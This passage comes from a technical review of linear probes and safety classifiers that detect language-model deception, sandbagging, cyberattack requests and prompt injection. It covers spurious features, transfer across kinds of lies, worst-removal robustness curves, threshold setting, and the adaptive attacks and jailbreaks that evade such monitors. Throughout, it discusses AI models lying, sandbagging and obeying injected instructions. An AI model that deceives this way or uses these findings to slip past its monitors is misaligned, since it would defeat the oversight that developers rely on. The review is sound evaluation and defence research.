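Here σ is the typical size of the model's error without an attacker, ε is the attacker's budget, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights in the dual norm for that attacker. Without an attacker, ε is zero and the expression equals σ², so the best weights ignore the spurious features. When there is an attacker, moving some weight to the spurious features raises σ slightly but can reduce ‖w‖ enough to lower the total.

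In their calculations, a larger budget led to more reliance on spurious features when it limited the total change or the distance from the original example. Capping weights, which made the spam and malware detectors harder to evade, is suited to a limit on the total change, so it could increase a probe's use of spurious features. If the attacker could change every feature by a fixed amount, the effect appeared only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the sound ones. Changing one feature doesn't reduce how much such an attacker can change the others, so adding features doesn't force the attacker to spread the budget.

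Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 image networks trained to withstand attacks. One test used pictures of land and water birds, with backgrounds that matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. When the background didn't match, all ten networks trained against distance-limited attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against small changes to every pixel. In another experiment, adding a spurious colour cue improved accuracy under attack, provided the cue remained correct in the test images. Spurious features can therefore help against an attacker who can't change them much, as long as the data doesn't shift.

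Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue the opposite in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, that a classifier should use many different spurious features. This can help when the features go wrong independently. Suppose a sound feature has a weight of 3 and a spurious one has a weight of 4, so a typical harmful text scores 7. If the spurious feature has the wrong sign in 20% of harmful texts, those texts score −1 and the detector misses them. If four independent spurious features with a weight of 1 each replace it, the score falls below zero only when all four are wrong, which happens in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of harmful texts. But if a single change of style reverses all four in 20% of harmful texts, the detector again misses 20%.

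Their evidence comes from averaging the weights of a pretrained image model and a fine-tuned copy. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models had got wrong. They explain this with the example of a brown-furred dog standing on grass. One model mistakes it for a cow because of the grass, and the other mistakes it for a camel because of the fur. The averaged model favours "dog" because both models gave that answer some support but favoured different wrong answers.

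Averaging two models can correct an input that both misclassify only if there are at least three classes. A harm detector has only two, and if two detectors' scores are both below the same threshold, their average is below it too. Diluting each spurious feature can still help a harm detector, as in the calculation, but only if the features fail separately. The fine-tuned model could also dominate the average because it was overconfident on unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points across five sets of such images.

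### Choosing directions that transfer

The alternative is to limit which features a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) does this with principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction in which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation, perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

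They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-playing responses and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. For each test dataset, they searched the first 100 components of the role-playing activations, repeatedly adding the one that most improved AUROC on that dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-playing examples, and the test dataset's labels determined only which components the probe could use. The search stopped at an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset.

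Such a search requires labelled examples of the deception the developer wants to catch, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-playing examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the difference between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would generalise. No component was rated above 6, and 19 were rated 6 in each of two runs. The table compares a probe limited to those 19 with the other methods on the two datasets where transfer was hardest.

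| Components the probe could use | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing features by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the labelled search on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Little can be learned from the third dataset, because the full probe already scored 0.874 there. The labelled search's scores are an upper bound, not a fair estimate of performance on unfamiliar data. The study also used only one model and one training dataset.

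When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the ordinary role-playing probe weighted most heavily, the resulting probe transferred about as badly as the original. Choosing the components most useful to a probe trained on the new dataset also failed, and did worse than guessing on sandbagging. This is likely because a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both datasets but point in opposite directions, so a weight learned on one dataset is harmful on the other.

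In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions without using the deception datasets. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and for the model's default assistant character, then found the principal components of these averages. Probes that used only three of these components transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as one would expect if the discarded directions contained shortcuts.

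Neither study tested the effect of losing one of the chosen components. A probe with three inputs may transfer better than one with thousands but be easier to defeat by suppressing a single feature.

Features that transfer well also may not be the ones that cause the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Of the 16 features that aligned best with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 that most affected the model's answer of "true" or "false". Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.02 features, so the two lists are related. But in principle, some of the other 14 features could change without changing the answer, which would weaken the probe while the model went on lying.

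### Training on more styles and more kinds of lie

A developer can also change the probe's training examples instead of its inputs. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test examples but failed when the style of the text changed.

The eight test styles included pirate speech, slang and formal academic prose, according to Papernotes' *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), an unofficial summary of the paper. Average AUROC across these styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Probes trained on four of the styles as well as the ordinary examples scored 0.979 and 0.983, respectively, on the other four. The larger model's activations therefore already contained a usable signal,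 which the original probe missed because its training data was too narrow.

Sachin Kumar also varied the number of principal components that a probe could use. With only the first component, AUROC was 0.61 to 0.80. According to Papernotes, it rose above 0.90 in every model with five components and to at least 0.977 with ten. These results show that the direction of greatest variation isn't enough on its own, but some other single direction might be. The probe on the full activation uses only one direction, w, and it scored at least 0.998. Kumar treats the results as evidence against the idea that deception is a single direction, but the probes' failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against one universal direction.

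The two studies measured different things, so their opposite results need not conflict. Sachin Kumar's Gemma tests counted how many components a probe needs on familiar data, and the probes improved as components were added. Yoo and Skapars looked for the components that keep working on new data, and their probes improved as components were removed. Both studies found that about ten components can be enough. Which ten matters a great deal for transfer. In Yoo and Skapars' tests, the components with the most variation did much worse than the selected ones on both of the harder datasets.

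Their remedies may also work in similar ways. If the training data contains both honest and deceptive examples in slang, a direction that separates honest from deceptive text only in ordinary prose becomes less useful, and training is likely to give it less weight. Varied examples can steer a probe away from bad features without anyone picking the components.

However, the style tests changed only how the text sounded. The system prompt still told the model to lie, so a probe could succeed by detecting that instruction. Papernotes reports that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. High AUROCs with such labels suggest that the probes detect the instruction more than the lie. The tests also don't show whether training on pirate speech would help a probe catch an agent hiding insider trading.

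Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did about as badly when the model had been told to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on all of these kinds together did well on every one, so a single direction could cover them, although training on one kind had not found it.

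Ying and colleagues built that probe using labelled examples of every kind of lie they tested it on, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind. It does suggest that a developer can both choose features and spread weight across them. They applied iterative nullspace projection to all the kinds of lie together, and each of the first five directions had high accuracy on every kind. After they removed four general directions, probes trained on one kind of lie still detected that kind, but their accuracy on the others fell toward chance. A developer could therefore spread weight over several general directions and leave out the specific ones. A single change to the text could still weaken all the general directions at once.

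Ying and colleagues also explained which probes transfer, using a measure of how similar two probes are:

w₁·Σw₂ / √[(w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while cosine similarity between the weights accounted for 56%. Probes with quite different weights can therefore make nearly the same decisions, because many of the differences lie in directions where activations barely vary. The measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, since calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie.

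The hardest examples may be the most useful for training. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. One plausible explanation is that an instruction to lie is an easy feature to learn, and the spontaneous examples don't contain it. Luikham also suggests that noisier labels discouraged the probe from relying on details of the setting.

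Some results on transfer are much better. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. To make the models comparable, the study described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 reference texts. The average AUROC on the two new model families was 0.933, falling to 0.821 when the method of eliciting the lie also changed. Across five languages, the AUROC was 1.000. The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, but the language result held when the study padded the honest prompts to the same length. This rules out length as the explanation for that result, but the probe may still have recognised the request to lie. Such a probe could transfer easily between languages and models and still miss a lie that nobody requested.

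### One general probe or several specialised ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should train separate probes for the kinds of deception they fear most. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair (an honest and a dishonest system prompt), the statements of fact, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Gemma-2-9B, the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

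They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt pair defines the labels. The probe learns to tell which of two prompts the model received, so changing the prompts changes its task, while changing the facts does not. The percentages also depend on what the researchers varied. All the training sets consisted of short factual statements, and more varied data might have explained much more of the variance.

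The table gives average AUROCs across ten deception datasets for Gemma.

| Choice of instruction pair | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The specialised probes helped most on a test of whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts facts it knows. AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default pair to 0.697 with a pair about lying under pressure. In one example from a related scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about aircraft software problems. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This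 resembles the obedience shortcut that von Klinski and colleagues found in other lie detectors.

The average of 0.797 is too optimistic, because it comes from picking the best of many probes after seeing their scores, and some probes score well by chance. Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best specialised probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated new examples for each of 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the default one on 12 of the 16. But the matching probe ranked among the top three of the 16 specialised probes for only half of the types, so knowing the type of deception isn't a reliable way to pick the best probe.

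Running many specialised probes together would spread the decision less than you might expect from their number. Six of them, including the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had scores with an average correlation of about 0.85, so they probably share features and would often miss the same lies. Keeping one probe from each group of similar probes would preserve most of the variety.

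Training on labelled examples of the target behaviour raised scores more than choosing the right instruction pair did. For nine of the ten evaluation datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Those scores may partly reflect shortcuts within each dataset, as the near-perfect scores of the sandbagging probes on the small models probably did.

### Removing a spurious feature from the training data

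If a developer knows or suspects which feature is at fault, research on spurious correlations offers more direct remedies, such as counterfactual examples. These are training texts with a small edit that changes the correct label, so the unedited text stops predicting that label. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) used a statistical method to find the words that probably determined the label, replaced them with their antonyms and reversed the label. Ordinary classifiers lost 10% to 37% of accuracy on counterfactual texts written by people. Adding the generated examples to training raised accuracy on such texts by 12% to 25%.

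Few dangerous words have antonyms, but a developer could replace them with harmless words instead. Prompts such as "How to make a bread", which Wang and colleagues used for testing, would then become harmless training examples phrased like harmful ones.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simple linear model to show why ordinary training can't distinguish robust features from spurious ones. Edited examples can reveal the difference, depending on what the editor changes.

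Suppose two sound features and one spurious feature all equal 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless texts. The table shows the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

| Training data | First sound feature | Second sound feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Plus edits that reverse only the first sound feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
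| Plus edits that reverse both sound features | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both kinds of edit remove the spurious feature's weight, but the narrower edits also make the detector rely entirely on one feature, because any feature the editor leaves unchanged looks spurious. If editors always swap the name of a dangerous object and never change the stated intention, the detector may learn to ignore intention. The wider edits train the detector to use the right features and spread its weight over them.

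Reweighting groups requires no new texts. Suppose that of 1,000 training examples, 475 are harmful and French, 475 are harmless and English, 25 are harmful and English, and 25 are harmless and French. A detector that recognises only the language is right 95% of the time. If each example in the large groups is weighted as about 0.53 examples and each in the small groups as 10, every group counts as 250 examples. The same detector is then right on only 50% of the weighted examples.

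Weighting the examples requires knowing the language of each one, and it can't help if a group is empty. It may also have little effect on a probe that can fit every training example, because training then moves the probe's parameters toward a solution that depends on which examples are present, not on how much each one counts. Discarding examples until every group has 25 would avoid this problem, but would leave only 100 of the original 1,000.

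Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed keeping a trained network but replacing its final layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. The method assumes that the network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the group where accuracy is lowest, but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

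With this remedy, a guard model can be fixed without retraining the whole network. A linear probe is a single layer on top of a language model, so for a probe the remedy means training it on balanced data. But a few hundred balanced examples are too few to pin down thousands of weights, and the probe can learn new shortcuts from them. Limiting the probe to a small set of principal components would reduce that risk.

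Erasing the spurious feature from the activations before training is the remaining option, and it too requires examples of every combination.

The remedies differ mainly in what the developer must know before training.

| Remedy | What the developer must know or have |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples | All the properties that make a text harmful, so that edits don't leave some of them out |
| Reweighting groups | The spurious feature, its value in every example, and some examples of each combination |
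| Retraining the last layer | The spurious feature and a small balanced dataset |
| Erasing the feature | The spurious feature and enough examples to separate it from the label |
| Adding varied styles | Which kinds of variation to include |
| Choosing components by description | What the intended behaviour has in common across situations |
| Specialised instruction pairs | Which kinds of deception to expect |

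Even identifying the spurious feature may not be enough, because the feature-strength study found that a few counterexamples often fail when that feature is much stronger than the intended one. Varying the training data requires less foresight, since training on four styles in the Gemma tests also protected the probes against four others. It is therefore a good first step when a developer doesn't know which shortcut a probe has learned, as long as the data varies in the kinds of deception as well as in style.

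## How should a claim that no single feature decides be tested?

A developer can turn this claim into a measurement. It needs a written list of features, a set of harmful cases, a set of harmless cases and an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%. The developer sets the threshold t so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless cases. Then, for each harmful case, the developer finds the removal of up to k listed features that lowers the score most, and checks whether the detector still flags what is left:

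R(k) = share of harmful cases that still score above t after their own worst removal of up to k features

Plotting R(k) against k gives a worst-removal curve, where R(0) is the ordinary detection rate. The claim holds for this list and threshold if R(1) is close to R(0) and both are high. Both must be high because a detector that catches almost nothing would also have R(1) close to R(0). The test keeps the existing detector frozen.

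Research on spam filters has used similar curves for years. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. An opponent who knew the filters' weights could change a growing number of words in each spam email. With no changes, the eight filters performed almost identically at low false positive rates, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. As the number of changes grew, their performance diverged, and a logistic classifier with 20,000 word features clearly did best. All eight failed completely once the opponent could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) also tests classifiers at increasing attack strength, and treats a gradual decline in performance as the sign of a secure classifier.

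Biggio and colleagues also tested a version of the claim. They found that an impostor could pass an identity check using both face and fingerprint by faking only one, although many people had assumed that both fakes were necessary. At a threshold that normally let in 0.1% of impostors, the system let in 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. So R(0) was 99.9% and R(1) was at most about 30%. Real copies are imperfect, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

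### An invented detector

The detector and data in this example are invented. The detector adds up five yes/no features with weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The two features with a weight of 2 are different words for the same chemical. The test set has 100 harmful messages of four types.

| Number of messages | Weights of the features present | Score | After the worst single removal | After the worst two |
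|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

On everyday harmless messages, a threshold of 3.5 gives a false positive rate of 1%. Harmless messages about chemistry score higher, so a 1% rate on them requires a threshold of 5.5. The developer can also count the two words for the chemical as one feature, because a writer who avoids one will probably avoid the other.

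| Features removed (k) | Everyday data, five features | Everyday data, two words as one | Chemistry data, five features | Chemistry data, two words as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every column uses the same detector and harmful messages, but the share of those messages still detected after one feature is removed ranges from 90% to zero. A developer could truthfully report any of these numbers, so the claim means little without the list of features and the harmless data used in the test.

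A longer list of features isn't necessarily a stricter test, because splitting one feature into several makes each removal smaller and can raise the curve. Leaving a feature off the list can also raise the curve, and can never lower it. If the detector ignores every feature on the list, the curve is flat. It would help if someone other than the detector's developer wrote the list before seeing any results.

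Finding the worst removal is easy here because the features' contributions are added together. Other detectors require a search through combinations, as with occlusion, and a search that misses the worst combination makes R(k) too high. Each altered message must also remain harmful.

### How many harmless cases fix a threshold?

The curve uses a detection rate at one threshold because a detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions.

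Part of the gap arises because the AUROC ranked single attempts, while the threshold applied to whole tasks. Each task had up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any of them counted as an alarm for the task. If every harmless attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one. A threshold for whole tasks therefore has to be much stricter than one for single attempts. A worst-removal curve also requires deciding whether a "case" is a message, a conversation or a task.

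Setting a threshold also takes a minimum number of harmless cases. The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest harmless score. Its true false positive rate exceeds α only if all m harmless cases happen to fall outside the top-scoring α of harmless cases in general, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that risk below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a false positive rate of 10% requires 29 independent harmless cases, 5% requires 59, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold.

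Even with enough cases to set a threshold, the false alarm rate can miss its target if the new data differ from those cases. In the test with planted instructions, Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting thresholds, but thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed 19% to 20% for several monitors. A worst-removal curve drawn at such a threshold would look better than it should, because a detector catches more when it is allowed nearly twice as many false alarms.

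### Which harmless cases?

The invented chemistry messages closely resemble prompts used in a real study, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect prompt injection. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of security-related prompts from public collections, and 48% of harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks. The last two groups are deliberately hard, so their results don't estimate the false positive rate in normal use, but they show how much a developer's choice of test data can change the result.

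Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, the detector was confidently wrong about 32% of the hard harmless prompts, scoring them 0.9 or more out of 1. Across five runs, the threshold that worked best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, although accuracy on ordinary test data hardly varied. A curve should therefore come from several training runs, each with its own threshold.

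Extra training can also make harmless data misleading for setting a threshold. When Shire and Kim added harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training set, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts they had written themselves but remained common on the public ones. A threshold set on examples like those added in training would be too low for other security-related prompts.

Removing a feature can itself make a text look suspicious. A detector that flags every altered message would have a flat worst-removal curve even though it would be useless. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) controls for this by pairing altered attacks with harmless queries altered in the same way. A worst-removal test can use the same kind of pairing and report the false positive rate after removal beside R(k).

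### Testing Gemini's probes on unfamiliar data

The list can also leave out changes that affect all the features at once, such as a much longer prompt. Kramár and colleagues built their tests around changes of this kind. Their probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers kept some kinds of data out of both training and validation.

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
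|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts and short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless prompts and conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts and long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks and automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one split. The ordinary harmless prompts involved coding in the test set but not in the validation set. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the red-teaming data, a language model reworded each attack, and a second check confirmed that the answer was still harmful.

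The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The selected probe does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red teaming missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
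|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

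On short attacks, the five detectors differed by only about five percentage points. The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks, and the selected probe missed 3%. The test needed long harmless prompts as much as long attacks, because only the results on the harmless ones (the last column) show that the probe using just the highest-scoring tokens is not the best. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

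The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Its training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, which may be part of the reason.

Kramár and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the threshold. They chose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and missed 42% of the red-teaming attacks. In an earlier version, they counted a false alarm as fifty times as bad, and the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and missed 70% of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher weighted error than the selected probe under the earlier weighting but a lower one under the final weighting.

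A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error. The probe sent only cases with intermediate scores to Gemini, about 8% of the total, though an appendix to the study gives the share as about 3%. The cascade's advantage is uncertain because its error range overlaps with those of the probe and Gemini alone.

These tests show which kinds of data a probe fails on, but not whether its decisions depend on a single feature. Computing a worst-removal curve separately for short, long and multi-turn attacks would show both. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce how often adaptive attacks succeed, so even good results on all nine kinds of test data would not have shown that the probes could withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

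### An opponent who chooses the removal

A detector can survive every removal in a fixed set and still fail when an opponent picks among them. Suppose half the harmful messages get their whole score from word A and the other half from word B. Removing A from every message leaves the detector with 50% of them, and so does removing B. An opponent who removes A from the first half and B from the second leaves it with none. In general,

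average of each message's worst result ≤ worst average result of any one removal

The worst-removal curve allows for this, because it picks the worst removal separately for each message. But it covers only the listed features, and an opponent can also add text, combine changes or find a weakness that nobody listed. R(k) is therefore the highest detection rate the developer can expect against an opponent who knows the detector and can make at least the listed removals. An opponent without that knowledge may evade detection less often, at least at first.

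More ordinary test data does not close this gap. Biggio and colleagues explain that ordinary testing assumes future cases will resemble the ones already collected. But an opponent adapts to the detector, so cases collected before the detector existed can't include those adaptations. Biggio and colleagues recommend stating what the simulated opponent wants, knows and can change, so that readers can see the test's limits.

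Fixed tests can make a safety classifier or probe look more robust than it is. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attacks built from fixed templates succeeded only 1% of the time against fine-tuned safety classifiers, but the classifiers remained vulnerable to inputs optimised against them. In the study of seven safeguards, a probe that blocked most plain harmful prompts blocked none of those that a search had adapted to it. Optimising either a model or an input against a detector can lower the detector's score.

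A request with a 20% chance of getting through on each try has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting through at least once in ten independent tries. An adaptive evaluation should therefore report how the detection rate changes with the number of attempts, as well as with the number of features removed. The automated red teaming of Gemini's probes used one rewording per request. Kramár and colleagues also tried letting the attacking model learn from its failures over ten turns, but this did no better than ten independent first attempts. That result is better evidence about the attacking model they used than about what a skilled person could do.

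### When there are few harmful examples

Each point on the curve is a share of the harmful cases, so it is imprecise when the test has few of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual normal approximation gives unreliable error ranges for small samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remain reliable. Suppose removing a feature hides none of ten harmful cases. For the share of harmful cases that the removal would hide in general, the normal approximation gives a range of zero width, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

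| Harmful cases | Hidden by the removal | 95% Wilson interval for the share hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |

To show that removing a feature hides less than 5% of harmful cases from a detector, a developer needs to test at least 73 such cases and find that the detector still catches them all. A smaller test can still expose a bad detector. One of Gao's probes caught none of 38 tasks, which gives an interval of 0% to 9% for its detection rate.

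The test cases also have to be independent. The Gemini study tested its probes on 17,108 jailbreak prompts, but these were made by applying a list of known jailbreaks to a much smaller set of requests. If a probe relies on one feature of a request, it may miss many versions of that request together, so the effective sample is smaller than 17,108.

Training needs fewer examples than testing does. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples (spam emails or dishonest answers) and many negative ones. For spam, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on average for the five best probes. For dishonesty, using 340 negative examples raised the share caught by 3 points. With 50 to 150 positive examples,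 the gains in AUROC nearly vanished.

They also had a language model write extra spam examples. A moderate number helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Too many made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style, a spurious feature introduced by the extra examples.

However, positive examples were scarce only in training, and Tyagi and Heimersheim measured the results on separate test sets that were half positive. A developer with only ten real cases of a rare behaviour could train such a probe on them but would have none left to test it. Results on familiar data are a poor substitute. On text-message spam, the probes trained with many negative examples caught 3 points less than those trained on balanced data.

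For deception, even a large test set may not contain the right cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that gives false answers may instead be playing a character, following a learned reflex, or believing what its prompt says. Smith et al. illustrate the role-playing problem with MASK, the benchmark Tyagi and Heimersheim used for dishonesty.

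Uncertain labels affect a removal test in two ways. If three of ten "deceptive" examples are really role-play, a perfect detector of strategic deception would appear to miss 30% of the deceptive examples before anything is removed. The removal can also change the correct label. For example, deleting an instruction to lie may stop the model from lying, in which case the detector's score should fall.
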